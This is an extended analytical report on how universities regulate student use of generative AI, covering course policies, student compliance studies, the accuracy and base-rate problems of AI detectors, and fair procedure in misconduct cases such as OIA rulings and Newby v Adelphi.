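National bodies have mostly let universities set their own rules. Australia's regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency, has put more pressure on universities than most of these bodies have. In 2024 it asked every higher education provider for a plan to deal with the risk that generative AI poses to the integrity of its degrees. Universities had to show how they would protect their assessments, but the request didn't specify which uses of AI lecturers should allow, such as making outlines.

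In England and Wales, students can challenge a university's decision before the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. In July 2025 the Office published four case summaries involving accusations of AI misconduct, and in three of them it upheld or partly upheld the student's complaint, according to HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026). Four selected cases can't be used to estimate how often universities get these decisions wrong, but they show that a university may have to justify to an outside body how it applied its own rules.

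China's exam shutdown went much further than either, but it protected admission to university rather than coursework. The AI companies themselves disabled the tools, and none had made an official statement when Mothership reported the story.

### One rule or many?

The argument for letting instructors decide is that courses teach different skills. An AI-generated outline is a minor convenience in a statistics course, but outlining is a large part of the work in a course on academic writing. A university-wide ban would prevent computing students from practising with tools that their future employers expect them to use, and a university-wide permission would let students in writing courses avoid writing. Brown's committee therefore wants an instructor's professional judgement to take precedence over its proposed baseline.

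Because of that flexibility, students have to keep track of which rules apply. In a survey of 31 Brandeis students by The Justice, 77% said that AI policies differed between their courses, and more than half misunderstood the rule that applied when an instructor had not given permission. The sample is very small and self-selected, but the problem is plausible. Under Brown's plan, the economics student might have to check the assignment sheet, the syllabus, her department's standards and the university's baseline before asking an AI tool for an outline.

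A uniform rule would spare her this. Students would also find it harder to claim that they had confused one course's policy with another's, and those whose lecturer never wrote a policy would still have one. But a rule general enough for every course tends to be vague where students most need an answer. "Use AI responsibly" applies to both economics and dance, but it doesn't tell a student whether she may use AI for the outline.

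Andrew Ellis and Sarah Dégallier Rochat object to such policies for another reason. Universities often expect students to spot bias and factual errors in AI output, to avoid plagiarism although chatbots don't reliably track their sources, and to consider environmental effects without clear data on energy use. Ellis and Dégallier Rochat argue that this would be hard even for an expert and that a beginner can't do it. They want teachers to decide which parts of a task students have to do themselves and to explain why. Their argument counts against leaving everything to students, but it also supports local rules, because only someone who knows the course can say which parts students have to do themselves.

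Common labels with local choices are a sensible compromise. If "planning only" means the same thing in every department, the economics student can learn the categories once and then check which one applies. Her courses will still have different rules, but she won't have to work out what each lecturer means by "limited use". Some Brandeis students suggested setting expectations by department, which would also reduce the number of rules. That would suit departments whose courses teach similar skills, but it may suit economics less well because its students both write essays and do coding exercises.

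### Are universities repeating the mistakes of plagiarism policy?

Özgür Çelik, who teaches English at Balıkesir University in Turkey, thinks the whole debate overlooks students who write in a second language. In *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies*, Çelik (2026) argues that universities used to treat copying as a moral failure when it was often a stage in learning to write. Many novice writers go through "patchwriting", copying a source and changing some of the words. Universities sent these students to misconduct panels when they needed teaching. They also applied one standard of acceptable help to students with very different needs, and trusted software to identify the guilty.

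Çelik sees the same errors in AI policy. He points out that a seemingly neutral rule allowing AI for brainstorming but not for generating text assumes that writers don't find producing the language difficult. A native speaker who gets help with ideas can write them up easily, but a second-language student may have good ideas about the minimum wage and struggle to express them. The rule denies her the help she needs most.

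He adds that universities report international students for misconduct two to three times as often as domestic students, though the two groups actually commit it at similar rates, and that AI detectors tend to make this worse. HEPI shares the concern and notes that three of the adjudicator's four published cases involved international or second-language students.

Submitting a generated essay is only partly comparable to plagiarism. A student who patchwrites has at least read the source and chosen which words to change, so a teacher can build on that work. A student who submits a generated essay may have read nothing. Chirikov's survey of cheating also found that some students know they may be breaking a rule. It would therefore be a mistake to treat all of these cases as developmental problems, or none of them.

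Course rules may also be less harsh on second-language writers than Çelik suggests. In the Texas syllabi, only 17% of the policies that mentioned editing or proofreading banned AI for it, so students could often get help with their grammar. That wouldn't be enough for students who can't write a first draft, but Çelik doesn't want a chatbot to write it for them either. He says that improving these students' English is a goal of the course as well as part of the mark, and that handing this work to a machine could harm both.

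His most useful proposal is that instructors should state whether they are assessing language, knowledge of the subject or both, and then test their AI rule on an imagined multilingual student. For the economics essay, this might take the lecturer ten minutes. If the marks are for economics, she could let students use AI to correct or even translate their own sentences, but not to supply the argument.

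Çelik also wants universities to assess drafts, portfolios and reflections, and to put multilingual students on the committees that write the rules. Adding students to committees would take few resources, but the marking would take a great deal of time in a course with 300 students. A chatbot can also now produce a rough draft, a revised draft and a thoughtful reflection on the changes.

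## Do students know the rules and follow them?

A course AI policy can affect students' behavior only if they know what it allows and are willing to follow it. In *It's OK Because*, Kim, Toyama and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 undergraduates from 12 American universities to find out where these conditions fail. All the students used AI for writing at least sometimes, and the interviews covered essays they had written with it. Students shared their chat logs, 14 also shared the course's AI policy, and five shared the finished essay. The interviewers went through this material with them.

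Kim and colleagues concluded that a course has, in effect, five AI policies: what the instructor intends, what the syllabus says, what the student thinks the syllabus means, what the student thinks is right, and what the student does. Something can go wrong at each of the four steps between them. The participants were twenty volunteers who all use AI, so we can't estimate from the study how often this happens, but their accounts are a good guide to how it happens.

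### From the instructor's intention to the syllabus

One student thought it was fine to copy and paste AI-generated text because the syllabus, which didn't mention copying, allowed AI for generating ideas. Kim and colleagues interviewed no instructors, so they can only presume that the student's instructor had a view on copying. But one of the researchers, who teaches, had to run a course several times before their written policy matched what they expected of students.

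Some instructors have no clear intention behind their AI policy. For the University of Washington study *Everyone's using it, but no one is allowed to talk about it*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 students at a large public American university between May and July 2025. One of them, a PhD student who also taught, had copied the course's AI policy from another syllabus and admitted to not knowing what the policy was or how to enforce it.

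### From the syllabus to the student's understanding

The syllabus is often only one of several documents that apply. For *Wording Matters*, Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 694 pieces of AI policy and guidance from 101 American universities. The typical university had six, from four offices. IT departments mostly warned against giving chatbots confidential data, while integrity offices concentrated on penalties, so a student who read only one document could easily have missed important guidance in another.

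At Middlebury College, Contractor and Reyes asked students whether the AI policy in most of their current classes was clear. Of those who answered, 79.1% said they understood when and where they could use AI, and 19.2% said the policy was unclear or vague. Contractor and Reyes describe the 19.2% as students who misunderstand the rules, but they did not test students' understanding. The figure may include students who correctly judged a policy to be vague and leave out students who were confident but wrong.

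The question also covered only most of a student's classes, so a student who didn't understand the policy in one course out of four could truthfully answer that the policies were clear. The share of students who are wrong about at least one rule could therefore be well above 19.2%.

Some of the students Kim and colleagues interviewed had mixed up the policies of different courses, and one had never thought about whether the course had a policy. Some students told Fu and colleagues that they stopped listening when instructors brought up AI, because the wording was always much the same. Even students who try to comply can misunderstand the rules. One checked the syllabus but misread it, and withdrew from the course after hearing the instructor announce that students who used AI had been sent for academic review.

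### From understanding a rule to agreeing with it

Many students in Kim and colleagues' interviews knew the rule but followed one of their own. They gave 23 justifications, most commonly that the assignment was busywork. Others were that the ideas were theirs, that the AI text sounded like them, and that copying from a machine has no victim. One student compared ChatGPT to a writing coach who suggests what to say next. The comparison fits some uses of a chatbot, but here ChatGPT had written the text that developed the idea.

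Fifteen of the 20 students changed or contradicted their reasoning during the interview. Kim and colleagues infer that students often come up with their reasons after acting. That is plausible, but an hour of questions about the ethics of a habit would probably make most people revise their opinions, even those who had acted in good faith.

Friends also influence what students consider acceptable, and Fu and colleagues found that friends' example often overrode the instructor's rules. One student whose professors disapproved of AI felt encouraged to use it after seeing friends get accurate answers. Another said you had to assume that everyone used it, even where the syllabus banned it, so abstaining put you at a disadvantage. Peer pressure can also discourage AI use, as it did for members of a hockey team who used it carefully or not at all because getting caught would have hurt the team.

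Middlebury students guessed, on average, that 65% of students regularly used AI for schoolwork, which was roughly right, since about 60% reported using it at least a few times a month. But students can know that most of their classmates use AI without knowing how many break the rules with it.

### From belief to conduct

Students also break rules they agree with. One student told Kim and colleagues about pasting in an AI-written conclusion against their own "moral compass" because time was short. Another, whose teacher had banned AI completely, wanted to obey but kept using it, and said the ban had produced only moral conflict. Of the five students who supplied an essay, two believed they hadn't copied AI text, but comparing their essays with their chat logs showed that they had.

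Workload explains some of these lapses. In interviews by Fu and colleagues, one student described uploading a programming assignment to ChatGPT and asking for the code when they still didn't understand it ten minutes before the deadline. Others started work later than they used to because they knew they could fall back on AI, so AI contributed to the time pressure that led them to use it. Students were also more willing to use AI for work that earned few marks or belonged to a course they didn't care about. This is a problem for instructors who set frequent, low-stakes assignments, because students feel least bad about delegating these.

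### What students say they would do under a ban

Contractor and Reyes asked Middlebury students how likely they were to use generative AI in a class under each of four policies, on a five-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely".

| Policy in the class | Likely or extremely likely to use AI |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 52.5% |
| No explicit policy | 42.2% |
| Allowed if cited | 40.9% |
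| Prohibited entirely | 13.4% |

A ban lowers stated use by 39 percentage points compared with no restrictions, but about one student in seven still expects to break it. The second row matters at universities such as Brandeis, where students may not use AI if the instructor hasn't mentioned it. Students there who treat silence as permission would be committing misconduct, perhaps without knowing it.

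Only 31.3% of students said they would know how to cite AI. Even if all of them were among the 40.9% in the third row, nearly one student in ten would be likely to use AI in such a class without knowing how to cite it.

Men were 10.7 percentage points more likely than women to expect to use AI under a ban, after Contractor and Reyes adjusted for race, type of school, year and field. The ban reduced stated use by about the same amount for both, but men started from a higher level. Black students' stated use fell by 24 percentage points more than white students', but the survey included very few Black students.

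The survey asked about a hypothetical ban, so it doesn't measure the effect of a real one. It could overestimate compliance because students answering it weren't facing a deadline or seeing friends finish sooner with ChatGPT's help. Some may also have been reluctant to predict their own misconduct, even though the survey was anonymous. But it could also underestimate compliance, since a real ban might deter more students if it came with a believable threat of punishment.

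It is also hard to infer behaviour from the answers. A student who is "likely to use AI" could break the rule once a semester or every week. Students may have disagreed about whether a complete ban covers uses such as asking a chatbot to explain a lecture.

Each student also rated all four policies, which may have encouraged them to exaggerate the differences. Contractor and Reyes cite a Norwegian experiment that avoided this by showing each student one policy chosen at random. In that experiment, a ban reduced stated use by 28.9 points. They find the similarity between the results reassuring, and it does suggest that rating the policies side by side didn't create the whole effect. But the Norwegian students were also predicting their behaviour in an imaginary course.

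### What students did

There is much less evidence on what students do when AI rules change than on what they say. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026), one of the few studies to record behaviour, compared two years of an introductory programming course with the same instructor. In autumn 2024 the course banned generative AI. In autumn 2025 students could use it freely, but had to explain their code to a teaching assistant every week. In both years, compulsory software logged every keystroke and paste.

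Pasted text made up 61.0% of the characters students entered under the ban and 68.1% once AI was allowed. After the ban ended, students pasted about as often but in larger blocks, which is consistent with greater use of AI. Fowles and colleagues found no sign that students spent less time on the assignments or typed less.

Fowles and colleagues counted any single edit that inserted more than two characters as a paste, so a student who moved her own code from one place to another would add to the 61.0%. The figure therefore doesn't show widespread disobedience. The seven-point rise doesn't measure the effect of lifting the ban, because AI tools had also improved and the weekly interviews, which decided 70% of each assignment's mark, gave students a good reason not to hand in code they couldn't explain. Without the interviews, pasting might have risen much more. The logs also don't identify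 AI-written code that a student read on a phone and typed in.

Researchers who need students to follow a ban on AI do more than announce it. For a laboratory experiment described in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes told one group of students not to use AI and had two proctors in each room record anyone who did. Students who are told not to use AI for an essay they write at home have no proctor watching them.

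Many colleges also ask students to sign a pledge. In *Do academic honesty statements work?*, Alm, Button and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which students received an honesty statement before an exam, and found no statistically significant difference in scores between the two groups. They used scores as a stand-in for cheating, assuming that students who stop cheating will do worse. Because scores are a blunt measure of cheating, the result is good evidence against a dramatic effect but only weak evidence against a smaller, useful one. For example, if 10% of students would have cheated and gained ten marks each, and the statement stopped half of them, the class average would fall by only half a mark, which is easy to miss among ordinary differences between students.

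*Measuring and Maximizing the Effectiveness of Honor Codes in Online Courses* (Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues) measured cheating directly in an online course with 409 students, before ChatGPT existed. A stern warning before the exam significantly reduced cheating. An honour code had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. This suggests that students pay attention to the prospect of getting caught, though it doesn't prove that honour codes are useless. Whether a warning would work as well against AI use depends on whether students believe they could get caught.

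None of these experiments tested a graded scale such as the AI Assessment Scale. A precise label would probably have helped the student who thought that permission to generate ideas included pasting text, but it would do little for students who understand the rule and ignore it.

Some instructors worry that teaching students about AI will encourage them to misuse it. *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025) surveyed computing students before and after a class on AI and its limits, and the students didn't report using AI more for homework or projects afterwards. That is mildly reassuring, but the study had no comparison group and relied on students' own accounts.

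### Why students hide AI use that the rules allow

Mehreen and colleagues found disclosure rules in documents from 96 of the 101 universities. But when they interviewed 20 students and 20 instructors about such rules, several students said they expected disclosing AI use to count against them. One thought instructors would consider them "lazy" and mark them down, and another expected more critical grading. A third preferred not to ask whether AI was allowed, fearing that the answer would be no and everyone else would keep using it.

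Students who disclose AI use may not disclose all of it. One of Kim and colleagues' participants took a course that allowed AI as long as students attached their prompts. The student submitted only the first few, because 25 screenshots of a conversation with ChatGPT would have looked terrible. The declaration would have seemed proper to the instructor, who would have badly underestimated how much AI had contributed.

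Students also worry about what their classmates think of them, which Fu and colleagues call "AI shame". One student had watched classmates turn their screens down to minimum brightness before opening ChatGPT. Another told only close friends about using AI, for fear of being thought a poor worker. In one group project, students who were using AI themselves accused a teammate of using it because her text contained bullet points, and wanted the whole document rewritten.

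These interviews show that students expect a penalty, but not whether markers impose one. One instructor told Mehreen and colleagues that undisclosed AI use was no "big deal" in their courses, and another said they graded whatever students handed in, mistakes included. But markers may be harsher than they realise. Researchers could test this by giving markers identical essays, with and without a declaration of AI use, and comparing the marks.

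Even a small expected penalty is enough to discourage students from disclosing permitted AI use. Declaring it risks lower marks or lost trust, and students can usually avoid that risk by saying nothing, because the instructor is unlikely to find out. Keeping quiet is therefore safer unless disclosure brings some benefit, such as useful feedback.

Mehreen and colleagues argue that, because of its wording, a rule that calls passing off AI text as one's own "academic dishonesty" leads students to hide their use, while one that holds them accountable for errors in AI output encourages openness. The idea is sensible, but their interviews can't confirm it. Students picked three or four rules to discuss, and the researchers didn't randomly assign different wordings to different classes. The two rules also require different things, so students might react differently to them whatever the wording.

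An instructor's attitude may matter more than the phrasing. One student recalled an instructor who encouraged AI use and asked only for correct citations, which made disclosure feel routine. In *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), design students who met to draft recommendations for AI policy spoke openly about their own violations. Four described knowingly breaking a course's rules, and one had received 80% for an assignment that AI had written entirely. Students can be frank when they face no consequences, but that is harder to arrange in a marked course.

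### Policing or guiding

In *To Police or to Guide* (Gu, Santo and colleagues, 2026), 13 computer science instructors at nine American institutions described what they do in practice, and nine of them said that enforcing AI rules was not feasible. One instructor could have spent hours a day on reports and managed to submit only a quarter of the cases to the conduct office. Another, whose syllabus treats submitting AI-generated code as a violation, called that "an empty threat".

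Attempts to catch AI use can also penalize students who did not use it. One instructor allowed only programming features covered in class and deliberately kept a task that tempted students to use one that had not been covered. About half the class lost marks. Many had probably used AI, but a student who had learned the feature from a book would have lost marks too.

Several instructors preferred to guide students. One shows beginners how to ask a chatbot for questions that help them find a bug, instead of asking for the corrected code. This instructor repeatedly told the class that the problem was failing to learn, not AI itself, and found that students then became much more willing to admit using it. Another has students fill out a form after each assignment saying who or what helped them, but reads the forms only if a problem such as cheating comes up. This saves time but gives nervous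 students some reason to leave things out.

Gu and colleagues favour guidance but acknowledge that their interviews can't show whether it works. Guidance should help students who don't realise they are skipping the part of the task that teaches them something, but it seems less promising for those who already know. Several students told Fu and colleagues that they remembered little of what they had done with AI but used it anyway under pressure. Students in the same interviews wanted to write AI policies together with their instructors. That might make the rules clearer and fairer, but students who helped write them could still break them when short of time.

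Other instructors have stopped trying to control AI use on homework and give more weight to exams. One of them said that students who can only get ChatGPT to do their work "are going nowhere", but conceded that this might be cynical. Another does not restrict AI at all, arguing that a policy is only worth having if it can be enforced. This instructor thinks even an expert would struggle to prove to a panel that a language model had written a student's work.

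## Can a university prove that a student used AI?

Because there is no source to match, many universities use AI detectors when they suspect that a chatbot wrote an essay. The best detectors have improved a great deal since 2023, but a detector's score helps answer only part of the question a misconduct panel has to decide, which is whether a particular student broke a particular rule.

### How a detector scores an essay

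*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) describes two main kinds of detector. One kind measures how predictable the writing is. A language model estimates how likely each word in the essay was, given the words before it, and the detector combines these probabilities into a score called perplexity. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, and if every word had a probability of one in 50, it is 50. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text. Some detectors also measure "burstiness", or how much the predictability varies across the text.

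Developers build the other kind of detector by training a program to distinguish human from AI writing, using a large collection of labelled texts. According to Epoch AI, a research group that has tested all three tools, GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, while Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers.

Either kind of detector gives the text a score and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) explains that a higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more missed AI text. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the student cheated, because that chance also depends on the share of essays written by AI.

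*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that AI detectors, unlike plagiarism software, cannot provide evidence that anyone could check. A student who gets a score of 87% can say little in her defense except that she wrote the essay.

Even a correct flag may not show misconduct. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a language model improve the prose of abstracts from published research papers. The detector Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. These flags were correct, because the researchers had asked for a rewrite rather than a grammar check. If a student did the same, her course's rules on AI editing would determine whether she should face a misconduct panel.

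### How often detectors are wrong

To measure the false positive rate, researchers need texts they know people wrote, and the easiest way to be sure is to use texts from before ChatGPT. Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 passages, including news articles, reviews and extracts from novels. Epoch AI used 495 passages of about 500 words by established writers. In the test closest to student work, Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran detectors on real application essays for an American master's programme (*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, 2026).

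| Share of human texts wrongly flagged as AI | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, everyday genres | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI, blogs, fiction and science | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Isley and colleagues, application essays, 2020–22 | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | Not tested |

These rates are low, but a detector that made no errors on 495 passages could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.6%. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) gives a tighter estimate for Pangram, which wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts.

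Isley and colleagues counted only essays that a detector classed as AI-written, and for GPTZero only those it classed that way with high confidence. Pangram and GPTZero also label some texts "mixed", meaning part human and part AI. Counting those texts too raised Pangram's false positive rate to between 1.4% and 2.8%. A university that treats "mixed" results as grounds for a case is therefore using a test with a much higher false positive rate than the headline figures.

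Detectors make more errors on short texts. When Jabarian and Imas tuned the thresholds to each genre, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.5% of extracts from novels, which averaged nearly 1,000 words, and 2.4% of Amazon reviews, which averaged 80. Originality.ai's rate rose from 0.3% to 1.7% and Pangram's from zero to 0.5%. On restaurant reviews of under 50 words, GPTZero's rate was 3.3% and Pangram's was 2.5%. Detectors are therefore poorly suited to checking one-paragraph posts on a course discussion board.

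Detectors rarely miss unedited text generated from a simple prompt. Of 297 such passages in Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed none, Originality.ai one and GPTZero two. Detection rates fall when the text is edited, and they also depend on which model wrote it. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* tested Pangram on abstracts that various models had rewritten. Pangram classed 27% of the social science abstracts and 45% of the health science abstracts as fully human. A negative result therefore doesn't prove that a student worked without AI either.

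None of these tests included Turnitin, the detector used in most of the disputes described below. The best independent evidence on accuracy is therefore about products that were never used to check many accused students' work. Turnitin's own estimate, quoted in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* by its competitor Pangram, is that it wrongly flags 0.51% of academic documents. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports an earlier Turnitin figure of 4% for individual sentences, and says the company declined to let the magazine test its software.

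Detectors' accuracy on recent writing is also harder to establish. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the unaltered abstracts from 2013–15, but 14.9% and 8.9%, respectively, of those from 2023–25. Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts and only 2% of the chemistry ones. Karr and colleagues connect high scores with long words and academic vocabulary, but this can't fully explain the theology result, because theologians presumably used long words in 2013 too, and Pangram flagged none of their abstracts then. More theologians may now be using AI to polish their English. But nobody knows which recent abstracts involved AI, so nobody can say how many flags were wrong.

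Human judgement varies even more. A University of Reading study found that 94% of AI-generated exam papers went undetected, according to AcademicJobs. Markers were less used to AI prose then, so that result is now mainly of historical interest. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate 100 essays, 50 of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. About two-thirds of the essays the officers thought more likely to be AI were among those 50, compared with the half expected from guessing. People who use language models every day may do far better. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study in which five such people made one error on 300 articles.

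### Writers whose first language is not English

The best-known objection to detectors comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but almost none of the essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The essays that all seven flagged had especially low perplexity, meaning their wording was especially predictable, as one would expect from writers with smaller vocabularies.

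The two groups differed in age and task as well as language. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* suggests that such gaps may come partly from the conditions in which a group usually writes, since tightly regimented writing may look more like AI output no matter who writes it. The 2023 detectors are also long out of date.

Newer evidence on bias against non-native English speakers is mixed. Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native speakers. But *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites another 2026 study, which tested 16 systems and found that English learners' essays were flagged more often.

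The choice of detector probably explains much of the disagreement. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT was released. The false positive rate was 0.0% for one detector and 100% for another. Four detectors that use simple measures of predictability each flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts. None of the 13 was a leading commercial product, and one of the researchers works for the editing company, which supplied the data.

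Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with its professionally edited version. Editing cut one detector's false positive rate from 17% to 8% and raised another's from 25% to 32%. Where a university allows proofreaders, hiring one could therefore make a student more or less likely to be accused, depending on the software. To settle the question of bias, a university needs results for the product and settings it uses, not just research on detectors in general.

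### How many accusations would be false?

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 50. Its detector catches 80% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 4% of the rest. It will correctly flag 40 essays (80% of 50) and wrongly flag 38 (4% of 950), so almost half of the accused students are innocent. The general formula for the share of flags that are correct is:

AI essays × catch rate ÷ (AI essays × catch rate + human essays × false positive rate).

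A flagged essay is more likely to be AI-written if AI use is more common or if the detector wrongly flags fewer human-written essays. The figures in the table are invented, and the detector catches 80% of AI essays in every case.

| AI-written essays in 1,000 | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 40 | 38 | 51% |
| 50 | 1% | 40 | 9 or 10 | 81% |
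| 200 | 4% | 160 | 32 | 83% |
| 200 | 1% | 160 | 8 | 95% |

The same detector can be nearly useless in a course where few students use AI and fairly reliable in one where many do. The lecturer doesn't know which kind of course she has, because she can't observe the share of AI-written essays.

Small error rates also add up over a degree. If an honest student submits 40 essays and each independently has a 1% chance of a false flag, she has a 33% chance of at least one false flag before she graduates. At 0.1% per essay, the chance is 4%. Errors added up in roughly this way in the study by Isley and colleagues. In the years before ChatGPT, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.1–0.3% of essays but 0.5–1.4% of applicants, who each submitted at least five essays. The risk may be much higher for some students, if something about their style triggers the detector every time.

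### What else counts as evidence?

Drafts are among the most useful evidence because they show how the work developed. A document's version history may show that an essay grew over several evenings, or that 1,500 words were added in a single paste. Neither pattern is proof by itself, since students also paste text from their own notes, and a chatbot can write a plausible rough draft. A lack of drafts doesn't prove that a student cheated either. Network logs add little because they don't show what the student asked the chatbot or handed in.

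Nonexistent references are stronger evidence than a detector score, because a panel can check whether a reference exists. Chatbots are known to invent them, but students also garble real ones. *AI and academic misconduct*, a set of case summaries from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the student ombudsman, describes a postgraduate whose university treated false references as a strong sign of AI. The student blamed poor record-keeping across a large number of sources, and supplied the correct references and earlier versions of the essay. The university couldn't show how it had weighed this material and offered to reconsider the case.

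Many universities question the student about the work in a viva. If she can't explain her own argument, the panel has good reason to doubt that she wrote it. But a viva only tests what she knows on the day. A student who wrote her own essay may have forgotten the details or be too nervous to explain them, while one who carefully studied an AI-written essay could do well. In one case, a university relied on the viva alone, although the student said that the long delay since submission had affected their recall. The OIA upheld the student's complaint. The questions had covered the subject but had given the student no chance to explain how they had worked on the assignment.

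A viva can still reduce false accusations. Suppose that 80% of students who used AI fail it, and so do 20% of those who didn't. In the first example above, with 40 correct flags and 38 false ones, 32 students who had used AI and about eight who hadn't would fail. The share of correct accusations would rise from 51% to about 80%, but about one in five students found guilty would still be innocent, and eight who had used AI would be cleared.

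An admission is usually the clearest evidence, provided that the university records it accurately. One student told examiners in a viva that AI had helped write their dissertation, but had not disclosed this on the required AI declaration form. The OIA did not uphold the student's complaint. In another case, a panel recorded that an international student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA read the transcript and found that the student had admitted only to looking up synonyms on Google.

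### From suspicion to appeal

The OIA's *Casework note* describes how a fair case should run. The university tells the student in writing which rule she may have broken and why it thinks so. It gives her all the evidence, including any detector report, well before a meeting. It asks how she prepared the work and invites her to supply notes and drafts. If it compares the essay with her earlier work, it says which pieces it is using. It also considers whether a disability or a different first language could have affected her writing or her understanding of the rules. If it finds against her, it gives reasons for both the finding and the penalty, and she can appeal.

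The burden of proof is on the university, so a student doesn't have to show that she wrote her own essay. The university must show that misconduct is more likely than not. This standard is called the balance of probabilities, or often "preponderance of the evidence" at American universities, and is much lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

This standard is poorly suited to detector results. In the first row of the table above, 51% of flags are correct, so a flag is just enough to make AI use more likely than not. A panel that convicted on that basis would punish 38 innocent students, even though it could claim to have applied the standard in every case. A flag from a very accurate detector could make it highly probable that AI produced the text, but the panel would still need to know whether the course allowed that use. It would also need something specific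 for the student to answer.

According to Wonkhe's November 2026 review, UK universities increasingly rely on declarations, vivas and admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. The shift is understandable, because all three get information from the student that the essay can't supply. A compulsory declaration also changes what the university has to prove, because leaving out AI use may itself be a breach, even if the course would have allowed that use. HEPI (2026) studied policies at 96 UK institutions and found that many require students to keep evidence of how they worked. This helps honest students who keep good records, but it could in practice shift the burden of proof to students if panels start to treat missing drafts as a sign of guilt.

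If a student takes a failed appeal to the OIA, the OIA mostly examines whether the university acted fairly and gave adequate reasons. If it finds a fault, it usually recommends that the university hear the case again. Few AI cases reach the OIA. It reported that AI cases had not grown rapidly in its 2025 casework, although universities had been recording thousands of proven cases a year. The *Casework note* suggests that students may be less likely to complain when the penalty is light or the university treats a first offence as a chance to learn.

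### Accusations that fell apart

In the ombudsman's clearest example, a university accused an autistic student of including large sections of AI text in an essay. The student described their planning and notes, and said that the software that flagged the essay had also flagged an earlier one, which the university then accepted as the student's own work. A panel gave the essay zero. The OIA found that the panel had considered the essay itself and not just the software's result. But the panel had not properly considered the planning evidence, and it had compared the essay with other work without showing the student everything it used. The university reheard the case and found no misconduct.

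One American case went to court. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted a history essay in November 2024 that he had written with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI to write it, and his parents ran it through two other detectors, which rated it as human-written. The university found him responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop.

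In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) annulled Adelphi's finding against Newby and ordered the university to remove it from his record. The judge called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". After the finding, Newby's professor had emailed him to recommend that he tell the integrity office again that AI had not written the essay. Marber held that the email undermined the original accusation. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice and ignored the results from the other detectors. The official who issued the finding then decided the appeal.

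Marber made no finding about Turnitin's accuracy or about who wrote the essay, although the ruling is sometimes taken as a verdict on AI detection. Adelphi lost because its reasoning and procedure were poor. A university with the same Turnitin score might have won if it had held a proper hearing and offered an independent appeal, since American courts generally give private universities wide discretion over discipline.

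Some universities have decided against using AI detectors. Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023. In Britain, *Keeping the learning real in the AI age requires coordination* (Abrahams and McVitty, 2026) describes universities as moving "decidedly away" from detecting misconduct and towards redesigning assessment and teaching students about AI. This is based on a review of policies and three online discussions with university leaders and student representatives. Abrahams works for Studiosity, a study-support company that took part in the research and has a commercial interest in alternatives to detection.

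### The case for keeping detectors

Markers can still suspect students after a university switches off its AI detector. In the experiment by Isley and colleagues, admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they thought AI had written, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality and GPTZero's classification. An applicant marked down on suspicion never learns of it and so can't respond. A detector that wrongly flags one essay in 1,000 is far more accurate than those officers were, and a formal case at least gives the student a hearing.

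Detectors may also deter cheating, though the evidence is indirect. Applicants to the master's programme had to sign a statement that they had not used AI, but the university didn't screen their essays. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written, so the ban didn't work on its own. Comparing this programme with a similar one that screened essays would show whether checking makes a difference. In the study by Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, a stern warning reduced cheating, which suggests that checking might too.

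Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution decide how many false accusations it can accept and then set the detector's threshold to match. With a limit of 0.5%, Pangram detected nearly all the AI text in their test, while GPTZero and Originality.ai lost accuracy under the strictest limits. Jabarian and Imas recommend a low limit in education, even though more AI text will go undetected.

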